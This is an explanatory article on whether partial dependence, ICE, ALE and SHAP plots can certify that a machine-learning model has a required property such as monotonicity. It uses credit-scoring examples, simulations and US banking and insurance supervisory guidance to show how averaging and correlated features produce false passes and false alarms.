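# Can global explanation tools certify that a model has a required property?

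## What does it mean to certify a property of a model?

Global explanation tools summarise how a trained machine-learning model's predictions depend on its inputs, called features, such as age, income or number of late payments. They usually produce one plot per feature. Lenders, insurers and engineers use them on models too large to read directly, such as neural networks or sums of several hundred decision trees.

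Three of these tools matter here. A partial dependence (PD) plot shows, for each value of a feature, the model's average prediction when every row of the data is given that value and the other features are unchanged. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot divides the feature's range into small intervals, averages the change in prediction across each interval using only the rows in it, and adds up these averages. A SHAP dependence plot has one point per row, with the feature's value on one axis and, on the other, the share of that row's prediction that the Shapley formula, a rule from game theory, assigns to the feature.

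People often read such plots as evidence that a model obeys a rule, for instance that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Christoph Molnar writes in his textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* that a PD plot can show whether a relationship is monotonic, meaning that it runs in only one direction. In a tutorial notebook on credit-card default, Hall (2017) uses PD plots, together with curves for individual customers, to "verify" a model's monotonic behaviour. Hall had trained that model under a constraint that forces this behaviour, so the claim had other support. Without the constraint, the plots would be the only evidence, and whether they are enough depends on the exact claim.

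### Properties as "for all" statements

Treat the trained model as a function f of several features, x = (x₁, …, x_d). Training is over, f no longer changes, and each input has exactly one output. Say that f(x) is the predicted probability that a borrower defaults and that feature j counts late payments. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, use this case as their example of a model that ought to be monotone in a feature. In symbols, the requirement is:

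For all x and x′ in D that agree on every feature except j, with x_j ≤ x′_j: f(x) ≤ f(x′).

D is the required domain, the set of inputs over which the rule must hold. The prediction can stay flat but can't go down. The definition compares the model's predictions at two inputs that describe the same borrower except for one number. Comparing groups of borrowers is different, because people with many late payments may get higher predicted risk on average due to their lower incomes, even if f lowers the predicted risk of some of them for each extra late payment.

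For a smooth f, Chen and Ye give an equivalent test, which requires the slope in feature j to be zero or more at every input. This works when D has no gaps along that feature. It doesn't work for decision trees, because their predictions change only at jumps and the slope is zero everywhere else.

A second property is that a feature has no effect:

For all x and x′ in D that agree on every feature except j: f(x) = f(x′).

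Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, takes this property from computer security, where it is called non-interference, which requires that the output not depend on the secret part of the input. Wurm adds that trained models should not be held to the exact version. If the secret feature correlates with anything in the training data, the model will fail the test, typically by a margin far too small to matter. The requirement is still a "for all" statement if we replace the equality with a tolerance, so that f(x) and f(x′) may differ by at most some small ε.

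Engineers often need a bound on the output:

For all x in a stated region R: f(x) ≤ c.

A controller's command might have to stay below a motor's limit for every sensor reading in the operating range. A single input can violate this rule, whereas a violation of monotonicity or "no effect" involves two inputs. From here on, a required property is any statement that must hold for every input in a stated domain.

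### Why one bad case outweighs many good ones

A "for all" statement is false if it has even one exception. Suppose that for one borrower in D, a second late payment lowers the predicted default probability from 0.30 to 0.28. Monotonicity is then false on D, however many other borrowers show the right pattern, and anyone with access to the model can confirm this by running it twice. An input, or pair of inputs, that violates the property is called a counterexample.

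Cases that satisfy a property don't prove that the model has it unless they cover the whole domain. A model with ten features, each with ten possible values, has ten billion possible inputs. To prove by enumeration that the model is monotonic in one feature, a checker has to compare nine pairs of neighbouring values for each of the billion settings of the other features. Those nine billion comparisons are feasible and would prove monotonicity. Enumeration is not feasible with a few dozen features, or with one that varies continuously.

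Random testing gives a weaker result. If one comparison in 100,000 breaks the rule, 10,000 independent random comparisons will all pass about 90% of the time. Ten thousand passes do support the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that fewer than roughly 0.03% of comparisons fail. But the required property allows no failures, and the share that fails depends on how the tester draws the cases.

A construction by Wurm shows how small the failing region can be. It turns a logical formula in n yes-or-no variables into a network with n inputs z and one extra input t, which runs from 0 to 1. The output is g(z) − t, or zero if that difference is negative. The function g is positive only at inputs that round to an assignment making the formula true. Everywhere else the output is zero for every t, so the network complies. Where g is positive, raising t lowers the output, which violates the property. If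 the formula has 30 variables and only one assignment makes it true, and each input in z runs from 0 to 1, the violations take up less than a billionth of the input space. Nobody trains a credit model this way, but the example rules out any general argument that a violation must show up in a reasonably large sample.

A certificate is evidence that proves the property holds on the whole required domain. Checking every case in that domain provides a certificate, and so does a mathematical proof about f, which software can sometimes find. Many examples consistent with the property are not a certificate unless something else about f rules out exceptions among the untested cases.

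### The answer depends on the domain

Chen and Ye give a small credit-scoring example in which one empty cell decides the matter. One feature counts payments more than 60 days late, the other counts payments 30 to 59 days late, and the model predicts these default probabilities:

| Payments 60+ days late | No payments 30–59 days late | One | Two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
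| One | 0.3 | 0.5 | |
| Two | 0.4 | | |

The data contain no borrower with one payment of each kind. In the five cells that do have data, the model matches the true probabilities exactly. The rule at stake is a relative of monotonicity: replacing a moderately late payment with a seriously late one must never lower the predicted risk. Over the five observed cells the model obeys it. Include the unobserved cell and it fails, because a borrower with one payment of each kind gets 0.5 while a borrower with two seriously late payments gets 0.4. (The true value for the unobserved cell is 0.35.)

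Ordinary monotonicity can depend on the same cell. If the model had predicted 0.25 there instead of 0.5, adding a moderately late payment would have lowered the predicted risk from 0.3 to 0.25 for a borrower with one seriously late payment. No row in the data would have contradicted that prediction.

So the question "is this model monotone?" has no answer until someone specifies D. Three choices are common. The data support is the region of feature combinations that occur in the data, here the five observed cells. The extended support contains every combination of the features' individually observed values, here all nine cells of the grid. A box of allowed values contains every combination within limits that someone sets in advance, whether or not any borrower has had such a record. For example, limits of zero to twelve late payments of each kind give 169 cells.

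If the box covers all the observed values, it contains the extended support, which contains the data support. A certificate for the box therefore also holds for the other two regions, and a counterexample in the data support is a counterexample for all three. Neither inference works in reverse, because a model can comply throughout the data support and still fail elsewhere in the box.

A reasonable argument for the narrow choice is that a box with limits on age and years of credit history will include impossible applicants, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years of credit history. A violation there harms nobody, and forcing the model to comply there may reduce its accuracy on real applicants.

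Chen and Ye's example also shows a problem with the narrow choice. A borrower with one payment of each kind could lower the predicted risk by waiting another month, until the moderately late payment became seriously late. If borrowers learn this, they will avoid the combination, and later data may never reveal the fault. The data support is also hard to define, since a finite sample does not determine where it ends. And if D is just the rows of the data set, monotonicity requires almost nothing of the model, because with many features hardly any two rows differ in only one.

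A workable compromise is to define the domain as a box, with a range for each input, and exclude combinations of values that cannot happen. Wurm's formal definition of monotonicity takes its domain as a list of linear inequalities, which can include constraints such as "years of credit history ≤ age − 18". A domain in this form is explicit enough for a reviewer to dispute.

### False passes, false alarms and the world outside the model

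Someone has to judge from a plot whether the model has the property, and that judgment can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, the plot looks compliant although the model violates the property on the required domain. In a false alarm, the plot appears to show a violation although the model has the property on that domain.

Averaging alone can produce a false pass. If one more late payment raises the risk score by 4 points for three quarters of applicants and lowers it by 4 points for the rest, the curve of averages rises by 2 points even though a quarter of the applicants are counterexamples. A false alarm can arise when other features change along with the plotted one, or when the summary uses feature combinations outside D. A false pass lets a non-compliant model go into use, while a false alarm wastes effort on repairing a compliant one. Whether a reading is a false pass or a false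 alarm depends on D, so a reading that is correct for the data support may be a false pass for the box.

All of this concerns only the fitted function. Molnar's chapter explains that the relationship in a partial dependence plot is causal for the model, because the model computes its output from the features, but not necessarily for the real world. A proof that f is monotone in late payments would not show that late payments cause default, or even that they predict it. Accuracy and compliance also need separate evidence. A function that returns the same number for everyone is monotone in every feature and depends on none, but it is useless as a predictor. The model in the table above fitted every observed cell perfectly and still broke the rule.

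The same limit applies to "no effect". A lender can ensure that a protected attribute has no effect on f by leaving it out of the inputs, but a postcode may still carry much of the same information. f then has the required property, but the concern behind the requirement may remain.

### What supervisors ask to see

Wurm writes that regulation imposes monotonicity constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. The main US supervisory documents on models in banking and insurance are less strict. They call for explanations and supporting evidence, but do not set out a "for all" statement to be proved.

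From 2011, bank supervisors' standard reference on model risk was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, in a joint action with the two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

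The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes validation as checking a model's "conceptual soundness" and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests that "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. It does not name any particular plot or property. It is also not binding, so supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

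Insurance supervisors are more specific. US states regulate insurance, and their supervisors coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) is a white paper for state staff who review the models used to price car and home insurance. It suggests that reviewers obtain a "rational explanation" of why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the predicted losses. The explanation should go beyond correlation, though NAIC does not expect proof of causation. The paper is guidance and does not change any legal standard.

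The NAIC wrote that item for generalized linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and pass the sum through a fixed curve. If a feature enters such a model once, untransformed and without interaction terms, the sign of its weight shows the direction of its effect for every policyholder. The reviewer can read that direction off the formula and spend the time judging whether it makes sense.

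Tree-based models have no such weight to read, so reviewers use plots instead. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) calls for at least one plot for every variable in the model and lists PD, ALE and Shapley plots as suitable. For variables of concern, the insurer should also explain why the relationship in the plot is reasonable. In the white paper, reviewers were to obtain an explanation when earlier answers had left concerns unresolved, but the appendix includes plots and explanation in what a reviewer needs to begin. In *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, a set of slides for regulators, NAIC staff members Kloese, Yu and Perez (2024) give a practical reason for working with summaries, which is that auditing every prediction for an insurer's whole book of business would be extremely difficult.

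A draft review manual from NAIC (2025) leaves each state to judge whether a model complies and bars NAIC staff from recommending that a state accept or reject it. A state reviewer therefore decides what a plot establishes, working from one or more curves per variable.

The appendix asks for plots of the relationship between each predictor and the "target variable", meaning the actual losses, but PD, ALE and Shapley plots describe the model's predictions. This difference matters to that reviewer. The appendix cautions that partial dependence calculations assume the feature is independent of the other variables in the model, but it gives no rule for drawing conclusions about any single policyholder from a rising curve.

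## Does a rising partial dependence curve show that the model is monotone?

A rising partial dependence curve does not show that the model is monotone. The curve can rise throughout even if the model lowers the scores of a fifth of people, or even most of them, as the feature increases. A fall in the curve, however, proves that the model breaks the monotonicity rule for at least one row of the data. Both facts follow from how software calculates the curve.

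### From single rows to an average

Take late payments as the feature of interest, j. Let f(v, x₋ⱼ) be the model's prediction when that feature has the value v and the other features have the values x₋ⱼ. The partial dependence function is the expected prediction at v:

PDⱼ(v) = E[f(v, X₋ⱼ)]

The expectation runs over the other features as they occur in the population. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so software averages over the n rows of a data set instead:

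PD̂ⱼ(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, say 0, 1, 2 and 3 late payments.
2. Take the first row, set its late payments to 0, leave everything else alone and run the model. Do the same with 1, 2 and 3. These four predictions, joined by lines, are the row's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve.
3. Repeat step 2 for every other row.
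4. At each grid value, average the n predictions.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) introduced ICE plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. These plots show the curves from steps 2 and 3 before they are averaged. They need almost no extra computation because they use the same predictions as partial dependence. *Function Trees* (2024) notes that estimating partial dependence takes one model run per row per grid value, so 10,000 rows and 100 grid values need a million runs.

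### What a fall in the curve proves

If f is monotone in feature j and v < v′ are two grid values, then f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ f(v′, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) for every row i, because the two inputs differ only in feature j. No ICE curve therefore falls. Averaging the inequalities over all n rows gives PD̂ⱼ(v) ≤ PD̂ⱼ(v′), so the partial dependence curve, which is the average of the ICE curves, doesn't fall either.

The PD curve is the average of the ICE curves, so if it falls between two grid values, at least one ICE curve falls by at least as much. If the PD curve drops by 3 points, for example, the individual changes average −3, so some row's prediction drops by 3 points or more. To get a counterexample to monotonicity, an analyst can sort the rows by their change, take the one with the largest drop and run the model on it at both grid values.

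There are two conditions. First, the required domain must contain both versions of the row. It may not if the feature is correlated with others, because step 2 can then create impossible applicants. Second, the software must have averaged the ICE curves, which it doesn't always do. According to *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, the default for some tree-based models is a faster method called "recursion". At a split on the plotted feature, this method follows the branch that matches the grid value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way.

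This shortcut can produce a fall even though the model is monotone. Imagine a tree that splits first on late payments (few or many) and then, on each side, on income:

| | High income | Low income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few late payments | 0 | 10 |
| Many late payments | 1 | 11 |

Going from few late payments to many always adds 1 to the model's output. Suppose that 90% of the training rows with few late payments have low incomes, compared with 10% of the rows with many. The recursion method then gives 9 for few late payments and 2 for many. If the two groups have the same number of rows, averaging the ICE curves gives 5 and 6. The "brute" method avoids this problem and is the only one that supports ICE plots.

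*Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) reports minor dips in the plotted average effect of a monotone model and attributes them to numerical approximation. So before concluding from a small dip that a model isn't monotone, it is worth finding a row where the prediction itself falls as the feature rises.

### Why a rise proves much less

Suppose that each late payment adds 2 points to the risk score of 80% of applicants and takes 3 points off the score of the other 20%. Suppose also that which group an applicant belongs to is independent of the number of late payments. The slope of the PD curve is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = +1. Five applicants are enough to show the calculation:

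| Applicant | 0 late payments | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 |
| B | 45 | 47 | 49 | 51 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 |
| D | 55 | 57 | 59 | 61 |
| E | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 |
| Average (PD) | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |

The bottom row rises in a straight line, yet applicant E's score falls at every step. Taking the line as proof of monotonicity would therefore be a false pass. More data won't help, since a million applicants in the same proportions would give the same slope. Impossible inputs aren't the cause either, because the features are independent and every combination in the table could describe a real person.

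The curve can rise even when the model violates the requirement for more than one in five applicants. If a share p of applicants lose b points per late payment and the rest gain a points, the PD slope is (1 − p)a − pb. This is positive whenever p is below a/(a + b), which is 40% for the numbers above. With other numbers, the share can be larger still. If the model violates the requirement for 90% of applicants, who lose 1 point per late payment, and the other 10% gain 12, the curve still rises by 0.3 points per late payment.

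A second model starts from the same average and adds 1 point per late payment for everyone. This model is monotone, and its PD curve is identical to the one in the table, so a reader cannot distinguish the two models by their PD curves.

Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* states that PD plots can show a monotonic relationship, but also warns that opposite effects can cancel out in them. Both statements are correct if "relationship" means the average relationship.

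### What ICE curves reveal

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the cancellation on simulated data. They drew 1,000 observations of three independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and generated the outcome as

Y = 0.2X₁ − 5X₂ + 10X₂ · 1[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The slope in X₂ is therefore +5 when X₃ is zero or more and −5 when it is negative. They then fitted a boosted model, a sum of many small decision trees, and plotted its partial dependence on X₂. The curve was nearly flat, as if X₂ hardly mattered. The ICE plot for the same model showed two sets of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

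A flat curve is consistent with monotonicity, but a small change to the formula would make the curve rise. If the threshold for X₃ were −0.2 instead of 0, the slope would be +5 for 60% of observations and −5 for the other 40%, so the true average slope would be +1.

The same thing happens with real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. The PD curve for pH rises in a straight line. For many wines with little alcohol, though, the ICE curve falls at low pH and turns upwards only where the data contain no such wines. These changes are large, as moving pH from its minimum to its maximum shifts predictions by roughly 40% of the range of the scores. If the model were required to be monotone in pH, this PD plot would wrongly suggest that it was.

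The same researchers tested whether that interaction exists in the data or is an artifact of the network. They placed the real ICE plot among 19 others, each from a network fitted to simulated data without the interaction, and found that it stood out only modestly. This result matters for studying wine but not for certification, which concerns only the fitted model.

Curves can have different slopes without violating monotonicity. In another of their examples, a model of diabetes risk, the predictions rise steeply with skin thickness for some people and stay flat for many others. Both patterns are compatible with monotonicity.

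*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises clinical researchers to add ICE curves to a PD plot, or to draw separate PD curves for different values of a second feature. In the 80/20 example, separate curves would show slopes of +2 and −3 if the analyst picked the feature that divides the two groups. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) takes the perspective of a person contesting a decision, and lists ICE curves among the more direct ways to detect a monotonicity conflict. Their own ICE curve is the right one for that person to examine, because it shows how the model would have scored them at other values of the feature.

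### How much can the eye check?

ICE curves start at different heights, and a plot of several hundred can look like a solid band. Goldstein and colleagues suggest centring them. Pick a reference value v*, usually the smallest observed one, and subtract each row's prediction there:

centred ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(v*, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾)

All the curves now start at zero, and any curve that goes below zero belongs to a row that violates monotonicity. In a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that predicts house prices in Boston, the PD curve for the age of the homes was almost level, but the centred curves spread out both above and below zero.

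A centred ICE curve can violate monotonicity without going below zero, for example by rising 5 points and then falling 2. To find such dips, Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each ICE curve, which must never be negative for a monotone model. For tree models, the change from one grid value to the next serves the same purpose.

ICE plots also become hard to read as curves are added, because the lines cover one another (Britton 2019, *VINE*). da Silva, Alvarez-Castro and colleagues (2023), in *SpICE*, had this problem with a data set of 70,817 apartments in Montevideo. The modelling package H2O avoids the clutter by drawing only ten ICE curves, however large the data set, but *SpICE* calls the result oversimplified. Drawing more curves brings back the clutter. If 1% of rows violate the rule, a plot of 1,000 curves will contain about ten that violate it, and the roughly 990 others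 can hide them.

The plot can also miss decreases because of its grid. By default, scikit-learn computes ICE curves at 100 evenly spaced values between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature. For a continuous feature such as income, the plot therefore omits the lowest and highest 5% of values. If the remaining incomes run from 20,000 to 120,000, neighbouring grid values are about 1,000 apart, and the plot can miss a dip narrower than that. Britton's tool places its grid values at quantiles of the feature, so the gaps are widest where data are scarce.

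Tree models allow a finer check because their predictions change only at the thresholds stored in the trees. A grid with one value in each interval between thresholds, plus one below the lowest threshold and one above the highest, captures a row's entire ICE curve.

### Reading monotonicity from plots in credit scoring

Practitioners have used these plots to check monotonicity for years. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommends PD and ICE plots to verify that a model is monotone "on average and across percentiles" of its predictions. This is weaker than the required property. In Hall's example, the ICE curves cover eleven rows, those at the minimum, the maximum and each decile of the predictions.

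*Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical example of reading monotonicity from a partial dependence curve. It compares models that predict which customers will fall more than 90 days behind on payments within two years, using 10,459 records of customers who had requested a home equity credit line. FICO, which released the data for a competition, required predictions to be monotone in some of the features.

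They compared four models on one feature, an external risk estimate for which higher values mean safer customers. They concluded from the PD curves that three models responded monotonically: a traditional scorecard, a support vector machine (a classifier that can learn curved boundaries) and a logistic regression with flexible curves for its features. The fourth, a boosted tree model, was non-monotonic at the edges. They also plotted individual profiles (ICE curves) for ten customers and cautioned that the average describes individual behaviour correctly only if these profiles are parallel.

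These verdicts are not equally strong. The one against the boosted model is a proof. Given that the PD curve is an average of individual profiles and the required domain includes those edges, some customer's profile must run the wrong way. The verdict on the scorecard is also sound, but because of how the scorecard adds points rather than because of the plot. It awards −11, −2, 5 or 14 points as the external estimate rises through four bands, and adds these to the points for the other features, so a higher estimate can never lower anyone's score. The logistic regression has a similar guarantee if it contains no interactions.

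For the support vector machine, the only evidence is the curve and the ten profiles. If 5% of customers had profiles that ran the wrong way, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time. Bücker and colleagues use the plots to compare models and to spot behaviour that conflicts with expert knowledge, and don't present them as a certificate. Plots are well suited to those uses.

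Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, plots PD and ICE curves for randomly sampled borrowers from two boosted tree models, one trained with monotonicity constraints and one without. On Taiwanese credit-card data, the unconstrained model's curves show dips in predicted risk as repayment delays get longer, which is evidence that the model is not monotone. The dips disappear in the constrained model, whose smooth curves illustrate the monotonicity that its training procedure imposed.

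### Counting violations instead of looking for them

Nobody has to judge ICE curves by eye. A short program can compare each prediction with the next one along the grid and report every fall. Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Trees*, did this for decision trees that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 had built under instructions to respect monotonicity. They took 100 test rows, ran each through 100 sampled values of every constrained feature, and counted a row as a violation if its curve went the wrong way anywhere. Their index is

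NMI = (B − A)/(B + A),

where A is the number of rows with a violation and B the number without. An index of 1 means no violations, and 0 means that half the rows have one.

Ordinary decision trees, trained without constraints, scored from 0.83 on heart-disease data (violations in 8.5% of rows) to 0.00 on loan-default data (violations in 50%). The GPT-5 trees scored 1.00 on three data sets and 0.99 on the fourth. Boosted models trained under monotonicity constraints scored 1.00 on all four. These constrained models are monotone by construction, whereas the evidence that the GPT-5 trees are monotone on three data sets is a count of violations in only 100 rows.

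Suppose an analyst also computes the ICE curve of every row in the data set and finds that none of them falls at any point. Then for each of those rows, with its other features held at their actual values, the prediction never falls from one grid value to a higher one. This is a much stronger finding than a rising PD curve, and the check would have caught applicant E. But the prediction could still fall between or beyond the grid values, or for a combination of the other features that no row has. The next applicant will usually have such a combination.

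A data set normally covers almost none of the comparisons needed. In the earlier example with ten features, a data set of 1,000 rows supplies at most 9,000 of the nine billion comparisons, or one in a million.

In small cases, ICE curves can cover every combination of observed feature values. Chen and Ye's credit example has two features with three observed values each, so three ICE curves for one feature, each with three points, cover all nine cells of the grid. If none of the curves falls, together they certify that the model is monotone in that feature on the extended support.

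## What happens to partial dependence when features are correlated?

When features are correlated, a partial dependence curve includes predictions for combinations of values that never occur together. Training hardly constrains these predictions, and they can change the curve's direction. The curve can rise even though the prediction falls in every comparison that the data contain, or vice versa.

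This problem is separate from averaging, which can hide violations even when features are independent.

### How the calculation leaves the data

Software computes PD by putting each value of the feature into every row, so PD for age at 20 includes predictions for 20-year-olds with 30 years of credit history. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, point out that if a model also includes gender, changing pregnancy status this way produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children.

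A training algorithm fits a model to the rows in its training data. No row describes a pregnant man, so a bad prediction for one does not increase the training error, and the prediction depends on how that type of model extrapolates.

When features are correlated, partial dependence can average predictions over two kinds of unobserved feature combinations, which Grömping (2020) distinguishes in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*. Some are impossible, such as a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall. Others could easily occur but are missing from the training data, and a flexible model may predict badly for them. Grömping considers the second kind the more important problem. It also matters more for certification, because a reviewer can exclude impossible people from the inputs the property must cover but has no such reason to exclude realistic people who are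 missing from the training data.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016; later versions add Zhu as co-author), which introduced ALE plots, includes a simulation of 200 points along the line x₂ = x₁, with random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each coordinate. Among points with x₁ = 0.3, about 95% have an x₂ between 0.16 and 0.44. But PD at x₁ = 0.3 uses the x₂ values of all 200 rows. If the line runs from 0 to 1, roughly 70% of those values lie outside that range.

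A table of correlations won't always reveal the problem. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for importance scores distorted by extrapolation, includes a simulation in which two features are uncorrelated but dependent. For example, if x₁ is symmetric around zero and x₂ = x₁², their correlation is zero, yet nearly all combinations of the two are missing from the data.

### A curve that is wrong in both directions

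Let x₁ be a borrower's number of late payments, and let x₂ be 0 for a new account and 1 for an old one. The data contain four equally common kinds of borrower: new accounts with zero or one late payment, and old accounts with one or two. The table gives two models' risk scores, in points relative to a baseline. The required property is that the score never falls as late payments rise, and for now the required domain is the data support.

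| Late payments, account | In the data? | Score, false pass | Score, false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, new | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1, new | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 2, new | no | 4 | −5 |
| 0, old | no | −3 | 1 |
| 1, old | yes | 1 | 2 |
| 2, old | yes | 0 | 3 |
| **PD at 0, 1 and 2** | | **−1, 0.5, 2** | **0.5, 1.5, −1** |

Half the rows are new accounts and half are old, so PD at each number of late payments is the average of their two scores. In the false-pass column, PD at zero is (1 − 3)/2 = −1 and PD at two is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The curve rises throughout, but the score falls by a point in both comparisons that the data contain. The rise doesn't hold for any borrower in the data, whereas in the earlier 80/20 example the curve described the majority correctly.

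In the false-alarm column, the score rises by a point in both observed comparisons. But the partial dependence curve drops from 1.5 to −1 because it includes a score of −5 for new accounts with two late payments, a combination nobody has.

ICE curves would reveal the false pass, because the curves for new accounts (1, 0, 4) and old accounts (−3, 1, 0) both fall at some point. They would not resolve the false alarm. In that case, the curve for new accounts is 0, 1, −5, and the plot doesn't show that no data supports the last value.

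### How trees, neural networks and linear models fill the gaps

The −5 and the 4 in the table lie outside the range of real borrowers' scores. Some types of model can't produce such values. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that the predictions of tree ensembles stay within limits set by the values in their leaves (the end points of the trees, each with a fixed prediction), so their PD curves keep roughly the right scale. Neural networks and support vector machines are smooth functions that continue past the data, and their predictions there can be far too high or too low. The paper offers this explanation for its results but did not test it directly.

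Those results come from a check on partial dependence curves for whole models. The researchers multiplied each feature's curve by a fitted coefficient and measured whether this improved on the original curves. In theory, this rescaling cannot help when features are independent. When features were correlated, it gave an improvement of roughly 1–2% at a correlation of 0.30, 4–18% at 0.60 and 4–59% at 0.85, depending on the case.

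Partial dependence (PD) can give a false pass even when the model's predictions are bounded. For example, a decision tree might split on late payments and give a score of 5 for none and 9 for two. For one late payment, it splits again on account age, giving 4 for new accounts and 10 for old ones. Among the borrowers in the data, the score falls as late payments increase, from 5 to 4 for new accounts and from 10 to 9 for old ones. Yet PD rises from 5 to 7 to 9. For combinations with no borrowers, the tree just uses the score of the nearest borrowers with the same number of late payments.

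Hooker and colleagues studied this behaviour in random forests. They generated 200 points from y = x₁ + noise, with a second feature x₂ that had no effect on y but a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and repeated this 100 times. Near the data, the forest's predictions depended only on x₁. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x₂. A leaf that covers an empty corner must also contain some training points, so each tree's prediction there is an average of points from one end of the data or the other. The forest then averages these conflicting predictions.

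The 100 neural networks trained on the same data agreed near that data but diverged more with distance from it. A partial dependence curve from a single network therefore depends partly on chance variation in the sample and in training.

In Apley's simulations, the outcome was x₁ + x₂², with no noise, and cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out data) favoured a tree with about 100 leaves. The tree's partial dependence curve was much too high near x₁ = 0.2 because there were no data with low x₁ and high x₂. At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.9, the true value is about 1.0, but a leaf that extends there from data near (0.9, 0.9) gives about 1.7. Such errors raise the left end of a curve that should slope upward, and can make it look flat or falling.

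Linear models avoid the problem because their formula fixes their behaviour everywhere, including where there are no data. Hooker and colleagues prove that the PD curve of a linear model is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, whatever the correlations are. Kronseder confirmed this on 20 simulated data sets of 500 rows in *PDP and Correlated Features*, a chapter of teaching material. The linear model's curves still matched the features' true effects when two features had a correlation of 0.9.

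Hooker and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, with ten features and 2,000 rows in each of 50 simulations. They measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the rows and recording how much the model's error grew. Like PD, this creates combinations of feature values that are missing from the data. When all the features were independent, the importance rankings were similar for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, that pair ranked above three others with equal true effects in the forests and networks, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. The linear models' ranking didn't change, so the error required both correlated features and a flexible model.

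In the same simulations, the networks' PD curves varied more from run to run under high correlation, and their ICE curves differed considerably from the true relationship.

### Accuracy gives no warning

A model can extrapolate badly and still have good test scores, as Apley's second simulation shows. Apley added noise to the outcome and used neural networks with ten hidden units. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation in the outcome; because of the noise, even a perfect model would have explained only about 97.2%. Yet over 50 repetitions, many of the PD curves were so inaccurate that Apley judged them of little use for understanding the true effects.

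Grömping measured the gap directly. The data were 2,000 rows from

y = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ + noise,

with a correlation of −0.9 between the features. The true slope in x₂ is 0.1x₁ − 0.5, which is positive for over 99% of rows. A correctly specified linear model explained 96.2% of the variation in the training data, and two random forests with different settings each explained 95.3%. Grömping then compared the predictions with the true values over a grid covering the whole range of both features, including the empty corners. The mean squared error was 0.044 for the linear model but 336 and 133 for the forests, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.2, 18 and 12. The noise in the data had a standard deviation of only 2.

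For the forest with the larger error, the PD curve for x₂ was almost flat and fell at both ends, although the forest's predictions tended to rise with x₂ near the actual rows. Each ICE curve rose briefly around its own row and mostly fell elsewhere. At any value of x₂, the falling curves outnumbered the rising ones, so averaging hid the rise. The PD curve's falls are close to a false alarm on the data support, but not entirely one, because when Grömping drew separate curves for four ranges of x₁, the curve for the lowest range decreased slightly even within its own data.

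These were accidents of ordinary training, but a developer can also build a model deliberately so that such plots look compliant.

### When the empty regions count

All these simulations compare a fitted model with the true relationship behind the data. Hooker and colleagues say they are interested in this comparison rather than in a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given and summarises its behaviour. Certification is a model audit. For an audit, a PD curve from an extrapolating forest contains no error, because it correctly averages the forest's predictions over the feature combinations used in the calculation. Its relevance to certification depends on whether those combinations belong to the required domain.

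*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises clinical researchers not to use PD plots when features are highly correlated. That advice is reasonable for someone studying the relationship in the data, but it is too strict for a reviewer whose property has to hold on a whole box of inputs, because the requirement then also covers the model's behaviour in regions with no data. Grömping likewise says that the choice of data for a plot should depend on where the model will be used, and defends PD as conceptually sound for a model that is correct everywhere.

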